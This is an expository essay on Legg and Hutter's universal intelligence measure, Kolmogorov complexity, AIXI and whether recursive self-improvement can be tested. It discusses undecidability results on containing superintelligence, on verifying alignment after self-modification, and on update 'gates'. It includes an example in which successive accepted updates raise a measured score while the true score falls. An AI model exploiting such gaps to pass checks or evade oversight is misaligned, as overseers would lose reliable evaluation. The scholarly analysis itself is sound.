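# Incomputable measures of intelligence and the testing of self-improving AI

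## Universal intelligence, Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self-improvement

Universal intelligence, published by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter in 2006 and 2007, is still the best-known mathematical definition of machine intelligence. It gives every agent, meaning any system that chooses actions, a single score for how well it would do across an unlimited range of tasks. The score is incomputable, which means that no program can calculate it to whatever accuracy one asks for.

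An older idea, recursive self-improvement, is that a machine might make itself more intelligent, or build a more intelligent machine, and that the process might then repeat. Laboratories arguably already use a weak form of it to develop AI. If nobody can compute intelligence in general, can anyone, including the machine, test whether a machine is making itself more intelligent? The answer depends largely on what the definition measures and why no program can calculate it.

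### Agents, environments and reward

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and looked for common features. Nearly all the definitions describe an individual dealing with something outside itself. Most also mention some kind of success, which implies a goal. The definitions also stress learning and adapting, which implies that the individual does not fully know its surroundings beforehand. Legg and Hutter condensed these features into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

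To turn the sentence into mathematics, they needed an agent, an environment and a goal. The agent may be a program, an animal or a person pressing buttons. The environment is whatever the agent interacts with. It sends the agent a perception, the agent replies with an action, and this repeats without end. Each perception consists of an observation and a numerical reward between 0 and 1.

Legg and Hutter use reward to give the agent a goal, as animal trainers do. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as possible, and what earns reward differs from one environment to the next. Building a goal into each agent would have limited it to that one goal. Explaining the goal in words would have required the agent to understand language, and even dogs understand little of it.

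Their illustration is a game with two 50-cent coins. In each round the environment tosses both coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. A correct guess earns both coins, a reward of one dollar, and a wrong guess earns nothing. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads or two heads a quarter of the time each, so the best policy is always to guess one. With heavily biased coins that policy may be poor, and a more intelligent agent would keep count of the results and switch to a better guess. The framework does not describe how the player works internally. An agent, written π, is a rule that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions and gives a probability for each possible next action. An environment, written μ, is a rule that does the same for each possible next perception.

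When rewards are added up over time, which agent does better can depend on how much weight later rewards get relative to earlier ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 a round, and then earns 1.0 in every round after that. After 100 rounds the first agent has 90 and the explorer has 36, but the explorer catches up at round 640 and stays ahead from then on.

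Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward, usually discounts future rewards by a fixed factor per round. With a factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 if it is ten rounds ahead and 0.004 if it is a hundred rounds ahead. An agent scored this way has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead. That may be enough for noughts and crosses, but for any such horizon, some task needs a longer one. Each choice of factor also yields a different measure of intelligence.

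Legg and Hutter wanted a single measure, so they moved the restriction from the agent to the environment. Their definition includes only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. Each environment's reward scheme then determines how early and late rewards compare, for instance by giving at most one half in the first round, a quarter in the second and an eighth in the third. The expected total reward of agent π in environment μ, written V(π, μ), therefore always lies between 0 and 1, and nobody has to choose a discount factor.

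One objection is that the real world has no such cap. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) answered that the universe does not itself assign rewards to particular agents. Something has to interpret the state of the world as good or bad for the agent, as pain does when a person touches a hot surface, and the cap applies to that interpreter. For convenience, they treated the interpreter as part of the environment. This answer seems adequate for a definition, but it means that the same chess board with a different scoring rule counts as a different environment.

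### Kolmogorov complexity and the halting problem

In the formal version, the "wide range" of environments became every environment whose probabilities some program can compute, including random environments. No program can reproduce a typical sequence of coin flips, but a very short program can compute that each outcome of a flip has probability one half.

There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all have the same weight, because infinitely many equal positive weights cannot add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simple environments, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. They pointed out that intelligence tests already reward this preference. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8 for the first four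 values of k, but its fifth value is 58, and no examiner would accept 58 as the answer. If simple environments have more weight, an agent that favors simple explanations will do better on average.

The definition weights environments by their simplicity, which is different from how easy they are. An environment may involve complicated causes and effects and still give full reward whatever the agent does. Such an environment is very easy, but the definition gives it a small weight because it is complex.

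Kolmogorov complexity measures simplicity using ideas from the theory of computation. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that follows a finite table of rules. A universal machine can imitate any other Turing machine, given a description of it, much as a single laptop can run any software. Kolmogorov complexity is defined relative to one chosen universal machine, called the reference machine, whose programs are strings of 0s and 1s. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine produce that object. In *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, Vitányi (2020) describes it as the length of the "ultimately compressed version of a file".

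A string of a trillion zeros has a very low K, since a short loop prints it. A trillion coin flips almost always have a K close to a trillion, because there are far fewer short programs than possible sequences of flips. For an environment, K is measured on a description of the program that computes its probabilities. A different reference machine gives somewhat different lengths, and so different weights.

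Running every program, starting with the shortest, and stopping at the first one that prints the object is not a reliable way to find K, because some programs never stop running and no general method can tell which. This is the halting problem, which goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. Suppose a program could always predict whether any given program halts. One could then write a second program that applies the predictor to its own code and does the opposite, looping forever if the prediction is "halts" and stopping if it is "runs forever". The prediction would be wrong either way, so no such predictor can exist.

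For K, this means that one can never safely stop the search. A 60-bit program may have already printed the object while a 40-bit program is still running, and the 40-bit program may print the same object later or never. Vitányi shows that longer runs give estimates of K that never rise and eventually reach the true value. But no program can decide, for every object and every running time, whether the estimate has reached that value.

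To prove that K is incomputable, one must rule out every method of computing it, not just the obvious search. Andrey Kolmogorov mentioned in 1965, without proof, that K was incomputable. According to Vitányi, the first written proof was perhaps that of Zvonkin and Levin in 1970. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) gives a very short version based on Berry's paradox, which concerns phrases such as "the smallest number that no phrase under twelve words defines". That phrase itself has only ten words.

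The proof replaces phrases with programs. Suppose that some program could compute K. A second program could then use it to take a number n, compute the K of 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and print the first number whose K is at least 2n. Such a number must exist, since only finitely many programs are shorter than 2n bits and each prints at most one number. The second program consists of a fixed part of c bits and the number n, which takes up only a few times log n bits, so the number it prints has a K of at most c plus a few times log n. For large n, this contradicts the requirement that the number's K be at least 2n.

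These cannot both be true when n is large. If the fixed part is 10,000 bits long and n is one million, a program of slightly more than 10,000 bits prints a number that no program shorter than two million bits can print. The only assumption was that some program computes K, so no such program exists.

K would be easy to compute with a device that could solve the halting problem, and any device that could compute K could be used to solve the halting problem.

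### The formula for universal intelligence

With these parts in place, the universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here Υ is the Greek letter upsilon, and the sum Σ runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward stays within 1. Each term is the agent's expected total reward, V(π, μ), multiplied by the weight 2^(−K(μ)). Every extra bit in the shortest description of an environment halves its weight. The halving is natural because a particular k-bit program has probability 2^(−k) of coming up when a coin flip decides each bit. Legg and Hutter use a reference machine on which no valid program is the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1. Υ therefore lies between 0 and 1.

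For example, if one environment has complexity 2 on a given reference machine and another has complexity 5, their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. These complexities are small to keep the arithmetic simple, and real environments would need longer programs.

| | Simple environment, K = 2, weight 1/4 | Complex environment, K = 5, weight 1/32 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | earns 0.9, contributes 0.225 | earns 0.1, contributes 0.003 | about 0.228 |
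| Agent B | earns 0.6, contributes 0.150 | earns 0.9, contributes 0.028 | about 0.178 |

Agent A scores higher, although a plain average of the rewards would favour B by 0.75 to 0.5. If B raised its reward in the complex environment from 0.9 to a perfect 1.0, its sum would increase by only about 0.003. To catch up with A, B would have to raise its reward in the simple environment from 0.6 to 0.8.

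The example also leaves out nearly all environments, and on this machine those could together carry a weight of up to 23/32, or about 0.72. The gap between A and B is 0.05, so results from the untested environments could easily reverse their order.

Legg and Hutter checked their formula against agents simple enough to reason about. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, would score very low because it excels in one fairly complex environment and can do nothing in the others. They rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of how much reward each action brought after each observation. This learner fails at a game that rewards the player for choosing a different action from the previous one, because its table doesn't record its own last move, but a version with a longer memory solves the game.

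The longer memory does not help with a playground slide, where resting at the bottom gives a small reward, climbing gives none, and sliding down gives sixteen times the reward for resting. An agent that looks only one reward ahead stays at the bottom, except when it climbs by chance, while one that looks two rewards ahead climbs. Legg and Hutter conclude that Υ rises from each of these agents to the next.

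These cases matter for testing because Legg and Hutter ranked the agents without computing Υ for any of them. They argued that each new agent can do everything the previous one could and more. This argument is informal, and the agent with the longer memory may well earn less in some environments because its bigger table takes longer to fill. Legg and Hutter add that for more complex agents, it is usually difficult to establish by theory which of two has the higher score.

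Υ does not take into account how much computation an agent uses. Two agents that choose the same actions get the same score, even if one needs vastly more computation to choose them. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, count this as one of the measure's two major limitations, along with incomputability. Legg and Hutter left computation out on purpose. They remarked that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call the rat more intelligent because its brain was smaller. The choice is defensible, but it has an odd result for self-improving machines. A new version that makes exactly the same decisions as the old one with a hundredth of the computation has gained no universal intelligence, although most engineers would value the improvement.

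Legg and Hutter explicitly offered universal intelligence as a definition, not a practical test, and defended the distinction by comparing it to randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity. Nobody can check for every regularity, so in practice people run many statistical tests, and a sequence that passes them all may still have a deeper pattern. If randomness were defined as passing those tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed. Legg and Hutter therefore thought it sensible to keep the strong definition and look for better tests. They expected such tests to sample environments and to replace Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure.

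### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter described the highest-scoring agent before the intelligence scale existed. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, which Hutter supervised, Legg (2008) traces the idea to Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s. Solomonoff's method predicts the next symbol of a sequence by considering all programs that could have produced the symbols so far, giving more weight to shorter ones. However, it only predicts, and its predictions do not affect what comes next. In the late 1990s Hutter combined the method with decision theory to create an agent that could also act, which he named AIXI.

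AIXI begins with every computable environment μ as a hypothesis about which environment it is in, and gives each one the weight 2^(−K(μ)). As perceptions arrive, it shifts weight towards the environments that predicted them well. Before each action, it considers the possible futures under all of these hypotheses and takes the action with the greatest expected total reward. Since its starting weights are the same as those in the formula for Υ, no agent can have a higher universal intelligence. This is partly by design, because Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to fit AIXI.

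The agent with the highest Υ score does not do best in every environment. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report with Legg and Hutter among its authors, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) stress that AIXI is optimal only on the weighted average over environments. An example from the 2007 paper shows how a worse agent can win in a particular case. A stranger lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or no?" for each in turn. The player gets the note only by saying "yes". Any sensible player says "yes" by the thirteenth note, and in this environment the stranger then shoots the player. A less intelligent player who had not noticed the pattern might have said "no" and lived. Agents score well on Υ by taking actions that are likely to succeed given what they have seen, and the less intelligent player's luck in one strange environment adds little to its score compared with its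 losses in simpler ones.

AIXI is incomputable, so no one can build it. Its starting weights depend on K, and even if K were known, computing the expectations over all possible futures would be infeasible in practice. Genewein and colleagues note that some algorithms approximate AIXI from below and are guaranteed to improve with more computation, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for each further improvement. They treat AIXI as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence, with present systems and any more capable successors below it.

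### Improvement, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement

A system improves when it moves up that continuum, even if engineers produce the gain by retraining it on better data. Self-improvement requires the system to do some of the work itself. A chess program that adjusts its own search settings improves itself, but the new settings make it better at chess without making it better at adjusting settings, so it soon stops improving. Self-improvement is recursive when each improvement also increases the system's ability to make further ones.

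The classic argument that such a process could go very far comes from the statistician Irving John Good. His essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; often dated 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind, making the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

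The step from the definition to "even better machines" is fairly secure, at least if better machines are possible. The step from there to an explosion needs more support than Good gave. If each generation gained only half as much as the one before, the gains would continue forever but never total more than twice the first gain. Good also assumes that somebody can recognise a better design, but he does not explain how the machine, or anyone else, would establish that the next machine was more intelligent.

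Good's machine designs other machines rather than rewriting itself, and current usage is closer to this than to the idea of a program editing its own code. Genewein and colleagues define recursive self-improvement as AI facilitating its own research and development, which leads to better systems that can facilitate the research still more. They explain that "self" refers only to the structure of the loop. The improvement occurs across a series of systems, in which each successor may be a modified program or a newly trained model. People can remain involved at every stage.

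They describe several routes by which this can happen. AI systems can write better code or design better chips for the next generation. They can also produce data, such as proofs, software tools or worked solutions, from which the next generation learns. A group of systems can divide up work and put the resources this frees into a larger, more specialised group. AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, is a small example of the data route, since each stronger version generated better games for the next one to learn from. It is also their example of a loop that levels off. They judge that weak loops of this kind are arguably already at work in AI development, through automated tuning of training settings, AI-assisted chip design and help with research code. They regard it as unknown whether these loops will speed up sharply or fade out.

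In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent is a rule that specifies how to act after every possible history, so anything it learns along the way is already part of the rule. A program that rewrites its own code in the thousandth round because of what happened in the first 999 is still the same agent, and its Υ has not changed. To ask whether the rewrite made it more intelligent, one has to treat the rewritten program as a new agent and compare the two from a fresh start in every environment.

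Genewein and colleagues make a related point about language models. Because AIXI is a learning algorithm, it should be compared with a model's architecture and training method together. A finished model should instead be compared with an AIXI that has already seen the same training data. When a laboratory asks whether its latest model is more intelligent than the last, it is usually comparing the finished models, which is different from asking whether its methods have improved.

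In either case, an improvement loop needs a signal of which changes to keep. Genewein and colleagues call the lack of a good enough signal the "Evaluation Problem" and consider it one of the most plausible practical barriers to recursive self-improvement. Because the loop selects strongly for high scores on its test, the systems may come to score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them, or they may exploit its flaws. If evaluation cannot improve as fast as the systems do, the loop may stall or degenerate.

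## The argument that self-improvement cannot be measured

If a program could compute Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence score, a self-improving AI system could use it to decide which changes to keep. No program can, so a sceptic might conclude that nobody, including the system itself, could test whether it is making itself more intelligent. Few authors make the whole argument, so the strongest version, which has four premises, has to be assembled from several works.

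1. Anyone who wants to make a system more intelligent on purpose, or to verify that it has become so, must measure its intelligence.
2. The only fully general measure of intelligence is incomputable.
3. No program can decide, for an arbitrary program, whether that program is more intelligent than humans.
4. Self-modification turns the system into a new program, so the problem returns at every step.

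If all four hold, the sceptic concludes, neither a machine that rewrites itself nor the people watching it can know whether the rewriting helps.

### Why improvement would need a measure

A system can improve without anyone measuring it, but the first premise is only about deliberate improvement, in which a designer or a machine chooses between versions. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of such processes and the obstacles to them, assumes that redesigned code needs testing. A program with one job is easy to test by checking whether the new version solves the same problems faster, with less memory or with fewer errors. A general-purpose program is harder to judge because a gain in one ability often comes with a loss in another.

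Yampolskiy calls this obstacle the "multidimensionality of optimization" and asks how one would compare two systems when one is better at chess and the other at poker. He even claims that no change is strictly an improvement. That is surely too strong, because a repair that corrects one wrong answer and changes nothing else is strictly an improvement. But the sceptic needs only the weaker claim that most substantial changes make a system better at some tasks and worse at others.

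Such trades make a general measure attractive. To judge from separate chess and poker scores which system is more intelligent, somebody must decide how much each game counts. Universal intelligence supplies the weights, since every game is one of its environments. Engineers could choose their own weights, but they would then learn only which system is better by those weights.

Yampolskiy adds that a self-improving system would have to test intelligence at levels above its own, a problem he regarded as unsolved in 2015. Examiners usually rely on problems whose answers they know, or whose difficulty they can estimate from how other people did on them. Once those problems are too easy for a machine, only unsolved problems are left to test it with, and nobody can say in advance how hard those are.

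Testing also takes time. A more complex system has more internal states and so more ways to fail, and a fault that appears once in ten thousand runs will probably escape a hundred trials. It also takes many trials to tell small gains apart from luck. If each generation needs more testing than the last, a growing share of the effort goes into testing. This is a reason to expect self-improvement to be slower than in simple models of an intelligence explosion, but not to think it impossible.

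Existing systems do seem to depend on measurement. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews language-model systems that revise their own prompts, memories, weights or code. It finds that even the most sophisticated, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites the code of its own agents, rely on outside benchmarks and on criteria that people designed. Language models that revised their reasoning without outside feedback often did worse. The experiments showing this date from 2023 and used models much weaker than today's, so the results may not hold for current models. They still illustrate why self-revision can go wrong without a good signal of whether a change helped.

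### Why the general measure is out of reach

Legg and Hutter themselves said that universal intelligence is incomputable, and nobody disputes this. The dispute is over the word "only" in the second premise. The argument for "only" is that any narrower measure uses a fixed set of tasks, and a system can get better at those tasks without getting better in general.

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) often means a system that can solve any problem. But if the class of problems is unrestricted, some will encode the halting problem, and no program can guarantee success on those. If the class is restricted until success becomes possible, that success depends on the restriction, and "universal" now means competent within a chosen domain.

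This objection does not quite apply to universal intelligence, which is a weighted average of an agent's performance across environments and does not require success in all of them. The average is well defined even though nobody can compute it.

Majumdar's positive view is awkward for the sceptic. In that paper, an agent is general only relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. On this view, Legg and Hutter's weighting is one distribution among many, and the second premise is false as it stands because no measure, computable or otherwise, is fully general. Anyone who said that a machine had become more intelligent would always have to name the tasks. A sceptic can therefore use Majumdar's theorems or the claim that universal intelligence is the one true measure, but it is hard to use both.

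### Rice's theorem and the recognition of superintelligence

The third premise is that no program can answer even the yes-or-no question "Is this program more intelligent than humans?" An answer would be valuable even without a score, and it might seem easier to compute because it doesn't require many decimal places. The premise rests on a theorem that the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

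Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, such as whether it ever outputs the number 7. It does not cover properties of how a program is written, such as whether its description has at most 100 states, which one can check by counting. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. According to the theorem, no single program can decide, for every program, whether that program has a given non-trivial property of what it computes.

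The proof turns any such decider into a solution of the halting problem. Let the property be scoring above some fixed human level on universal intelligence. This depends only on which actions a program takes, as the proof requires. Suppose that at least one program, Q, has the property. (If none did, the property would be trivial, and a decider that always answered "no" would be right every time.) A program that computes forever and never acts presumably lacks it. Now suppose that somebody has written a decider that is always correct, and let M be any program that may or may not halt.

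One can mechanically write a new program, N, from M. In any environment, N first runs M, discards the result, and then behaves exactly like Q. If M halts, N takes the same actions as Q everywhere and is therefore more intelligent than humans, but if M runs forever, N never acts. The checker's output for N would thus reveal whether M halts. Since this works for every M, the checker would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

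N is a strange program that no engineer would want to build. It could also run M for a million years before its first move and still count as equal to Q, because the property doesn't depend on how long a program takes.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies Rice's theorem in this way in a short section. It lists "display superintelligence" among the non-trivial properties and infers that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived". The paper states the theorem too broadly, for any non-trivial property of a Turing machine, when the theorem applies only to properties of the machine's behaviour. This error doesn't affect the argument if superintelligence is defined by behaviour, as it is for Legg and Hutter. If the definition also depended on whether a machine reached its answers quickly or with few computing resources,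 Rice's theorem would not apply directly.

They also give the undecidable question of whether two Turing machines halt on exactly the same inputs, which is more relevant to self-improvement than they note. If no program can decide in general whether two programs halt on the same inputs, then none can decide in general whether a rewrite has changed the original program's behaviour, let alone improved it.

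Alfonseca and colleagues also anticipate the objection that engineers routinely prove things about software. Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, works for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, and they give train scheduling as an example. They argue that a superintelligent machine would fall outside those classes because its programmers would use a language that can express any computation and its input would be the state of the world.

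Other writers hold stronger or weaker versions of the third premise. The Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, a press release about the same study, describes the problem as deciding whether a machine shows greater intelligence than humans. A forum post, *Can we create a function that provably predicts the optimization power*, calls it obvious that nobody can predict how effective an arbitrary program will be, and tries to find out what can be predicted for a limited set of programs. In 2015, Yampolskiy applied Rice's theorem only to a machine that searches all possible strings of code for a better version of itself. He accepted that programs designed with a specific goal in mind avoid the difficulty.

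Majumdar applies Rice's theorem to generality and comes closest to the sceptic's full conclusion. Majumdar argues that no computable procedure, including one that the agent runs on itself, can correctly determine for every agent whether it is general, even relative to a fixed distribution of tasks. The paper calls schemes for recursive self-improvement "ill-posed" if they rely on the agent certifying its own generality or that of its successor. The proof may have a gap, however, because Rice's theorem is about all programs, while Majumdar's agents have to stay within a budget of time and memory. The usual proof needs a program like N, which runs an arbitrary computation to the end before it acts, and an agent on a budget cannot always do that.

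The question so far has been whether one program meets a fixed standard, but self-improvement involves comparing two programs. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) defines a gate as any program that examines the current system and a proposed replacement, always halts, and either accepts or rejects the replacement. It proves that no ideal gate exists, meaning one that accepts every real improvement and nothing else.

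Their proof constructs a replacement that the gate misclassifies. The logician Stephen Kleene proved that a program can obtain and use a copy of its own code, so the replacement can run the gate on itself and use the result. If the gate accepts, the replacement performs no better than the current system, and if the gate rejects, it performs better. Moser and colleagues first prove this for a very simple score, which is 1 if a program outputs 1 on a certain input and 0 otherwise. They then show that the same proof works for any score that depends only on behaviour, provided that some programs score higher than others. Universal intelligence meets both conditions.

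Two obvious ways around the theorem also fail. The first is to let the gate toss coins and require only that it be right with probability at least two thirds on every pair of programs. But an ordinary program could work through all the possible tosses and take the more probable verdict, which would make it the ideal gate that the theorem rules out. The second is to require the gate only to find one improvement whenever a list of proposals contains any, instead of judging every proposal. Moser and colleagues show that no program that always halts can do this for every possible source of proposals, even if it can read the source's code. Zhang and colleagues also prove that improvement is undecidable in general for programs that modify themselves.

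### Why self-modification renews the problem

The fourth premise is that even if someone established that the present version of a machine is highly intelligent, the result would not carry over to a changed version. Yampolskiy observes that a proof about a program holds only for that code, and that recursive self-improvement replaces the code many times. He suspects that redoing the proof for a slightly modified program is easier than starting again. He also worries about small errors that do no visible damage, since they are hard to detect and can build up over the generations until the system misjudges its own successors.

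Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, states the premise mathematically. The formal version uses a fixed rule that takes any program and returns a modified version, and a property of what programs compute, which in that paper is a safety property. The question is whether the original and modified programs either both have the property or both lack it.

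No algorithm can determine for every program whether modification will make it lose a given property, provided three conditions hold. The modification rule must treat two programs alike if they compute the same thing. A program that never answers anything must lack the property both before and after modification. At least one program must have the property and lose it when modified.

The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "keeps its status under this rule". The rule's effect depends only on what a program computes, so this property does too. The silent program has the property, and the program that loses its safety does not, so the property is non-trivial and no algorithm can decide it. Gumbau Mezquita illustrates the conditions with the property of answering every input and a rule that keeps a program's answer to input 0 but deletes all its other answers.

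A stronger corollary in the same paper states that no algorithm can tell whether a program will keep the property, even given a valid certificate that the program has it now. This does not follow from the theorem, and the paper's own illustration is a counterexample. The rule in that illustration makes every program that answers all inputs stop doing so, so anyone who holds the certificate can safely predict that the program will lose the property.

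The stronger statement is true for other rules. Suppose the certified property is that a program answers 1 to input 0, and the rule shifts every answer down one place, so that the new program gives to input 0 whatever the old one gave to input 1. Even if we know for certain that the old program answers 1 to input 0, deciding whether it ever answers input 1 is the halting problem again. So no algorithm can decide, for every rule and every program, whether a certified property survives the next self-modification.

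Gumbau Mezquita's subject is safety, so applying the theorem to intelligence extends it. The extension is mathematically valid because the proof uses nothing specific to safety, and a property such as "more intelligent than humans" can satisfy the same conditions. The condition on the rule is demanding, though, because real rewriting works on code, and two programs that give identical answers may have very different code and therefore very different successors. The theorem is also about keeping a property, which is different from improving, since a successor could stay above the human level while being less intelligent than its predecessor.

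Gumbau Mezquita argues that testing again after every change is not enough, because a new certificate comes too late to help decide whether to permit the change, and no number of separate certificates amounts to a guarantee about the next version.

Moser and colleagues found that repeated testing can also fail without self-reference or any attempt to deceive the gate. Their gate counts only correct answers that arrive within a time limit, which makes the score computable. Suppose the first version of a system solves all ten tasks in a test, but too slowly to count. Its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. The next version solves one task quickly and eight slowly, and gets the last one wrong, so its measured score rises to 1 while its true score falls to 9.

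| Version | Solved in time (measured score) | Solved too late | Wrong | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| After 1 update | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| After 2 updates | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| After 5 updates | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Each of the five updates meets the gate's standard, so the gate accepts them all, but the system ends up solving half of what it could solve at the start. Moser and colleagues point out that an occasional test with a longer time limit would expose the loss. They leave open how fast the gap can grow when the system adapts to the schedule of those longer tests.

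### Three conclusions that are easy to confuse

The premises could support three different conclusions. The weakest is that no program can compute every agent's universal intelligence to whatever accuracy is requested. This follows from the definition alone and does not rule out estimates.

A second conclusion is that no general decision procedure exists. No program can take any possible program, or any possible pair of old and new versions, as input and always halt with the right answer. Rice's theorem and the results of Moser and colleagues and Gumbau Mezquita are all of this type. They do not rule out a method that covers only some programs, sometimes answers "don't know", or makes mistakes on some inputs.

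The sceptic wants to conclude that no test can provide evidence worth acting on about whether a particular machine is more intelligent than the one before it. Most of the argument's sources do not claim this. Moser and colleagues write that their theorems do not rule out self-improvement, or useful gates in restricted settings. Majumdar grants that an agent may improve measurably on observed tasks and finite benchmarks. Gumbau Mezquita treats it as an empirical question whether a particular system ever falls into the gap that the theorems leave.

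It is less clear whether Alfonseca and colleagues hold this view. They remark that people may not know when superintelligence has arrived, which sounds like a claim that no useful test exists, but the theorem they cite shows only that there is no general decision procedure. On the related question of whether a machine is harmful, they allow for approximate answers with an error rate that is small but never zero.

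The sceptical conclusion follows from the two milder ones only with further assumptions. The sceptic must hold that no computable stand-in for the universal score comes close enough to be informative, and that tests of narrower abilities, such as the ability to do AI research, miss what matters. The sceptic must also hold that a theorem about all programs lets us conclude something about the one program under test, which *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, denies. Finally, the sceptic must assume, as the first two premises do, that comparing a machine with its successor requires a universal score. A separate argument uses Kolmogorov complexity to deny that a program can make itself more intelligent, which would make testing irrelevant. The forum post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self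 improvement* quotes this argument in order to dispute it.

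## The case for approximate tests of universal intelligence

The sceptical argument assumes that no computable stand-in for universal intelligence comes close enough to the real score to be informative. Several researchers, including one of the two who wrote the definition, have tried to build one. They accept that nobody can calculate the exact score, but argue that a tester needs only an estimate and some idea of its error, much as a pollster can ask a thousand voters instead of all of them.

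### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient test

The most direct attempt is the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), which Legg and Veness built and tested on several learning programs in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). The formula for universal intelligence weights each environment by 2^(−K), where K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, so calculating it directly would require K for every environment. Legg and Veness avoid this by drawing environments at random.

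The tester picks the bits of a program by coin flips, or an equivalent random process, until the program is complete, and uses the result as an environment. A particular program of l bits comes up with probability 2^(−l), so a short program comes up more often than a long one. The tester then takes an unweighted average of the agent's rewards, because the sampling already favors short programs by the right amount.

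In the example from the first section, agent A earned 0.9 in an environment with complexity 2 and 0.1 in one with complexity 5. Suppose each environment has just one program. In 3,200 draws, the 2-bit program comes up about 800 times and the 5-bit program about 100 times. Agent A collects about 720 from the first and 10 from the second, and dividing by 3,200 gives 0.225 and 0.003. Sampling therefore gives the same contributions as the formula without anyone having to calculate K.

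The match is not always exact, because many programs can compute the same environment and each adds to the chance of drawing it, whereas K depends only on the shortest. The tester also learns only the length of one program that computes the environment, not the environment's complexity. But the method saves an enormous amount of computation. Legg and Veness mention an earlier test whose designers had to run over two trillion programs to find the complexity of a single 15-symbol program.

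Legg and Veness chose BF, a programming language with eight symbols, as their reference machine because random strings of those symbols make usable programs. A BF program moves along a tape of cells, changes the numbers in them, reads input, writes output and loops. In each round the program receives the agent's latest actions as input. The first symbol it writes becomes the reward, rescaled to between −100 and +100, and the next becomes the observation. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol so environments can involve chance.

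Some programs never finish a round, and because of the halting problem no general method can identify them all. Legg and Veness discard any program that takes more than 1,000 steps in a round. They argue that, for a tester, a program that runs too long is hardly different from one that runs forever. About 90% of programs stayed within the limit. Legg and Veness also discard programs that lack either a read or a write instruction. They run each remaining program twice, once with the sign of every reward reversed, so that an agent acting at random scores zero on average.

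The agent plays each environment for a fixed number of rounds, and its AIQ is its average reward over all of them. The fixed number of rounds replaces the unlimited future in the original definition, and the limit on computation steps excludes every environment that is slow to compute.

### How many environments a test needs

The number of environments a tester must draw depends on the precision required. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the average of n independent draws misses the true average by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). To keep the chance of missing by more than 0.01 to at most 5%, it is enough for n to be at least ln(40)/(2 × 0.01²), which rounds up to 18,445 environments. This calculation doesn't depend on how many environments exist, so it holds even though there are infinitely many.

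Judging a self-modification requires estimating the difference in score between the old and new versions. If both versions play the same environments, each environment yields one difference, which lies between −1 and 1. This range is twice as wide as the range of a single score, and the required number of environments grows with the square of the width, so estimating the difference within 0.01 takes 73,778 environments.

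Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, and a small modification is usually far from it. If the old and new versions earn nearly the same in most environments, so that the differences have a standard deviation of 0.1, the normal approximation requires only about 385 environments. Legg and Veness recommend testing both versions in the same environments when a designer must decide whether to accept a new version of an agent, so that neither scores higher just because its sample was easier. They also group programs by length and by the patterns of symbols they contain, and draw more from the groups that contribute most to the uncertainty. This made the test about four times as efficient.

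Reducing the margin of error from 0.01 to 0.001 would take a hundred times as many environments. An agent that plays 100,000 rounds in each of 73,778 environments makes about 7.4 billion moves. A small learning program can manage that, but for a system whose moves cost a hundredth of a cent each, the test would cost about $740,000.

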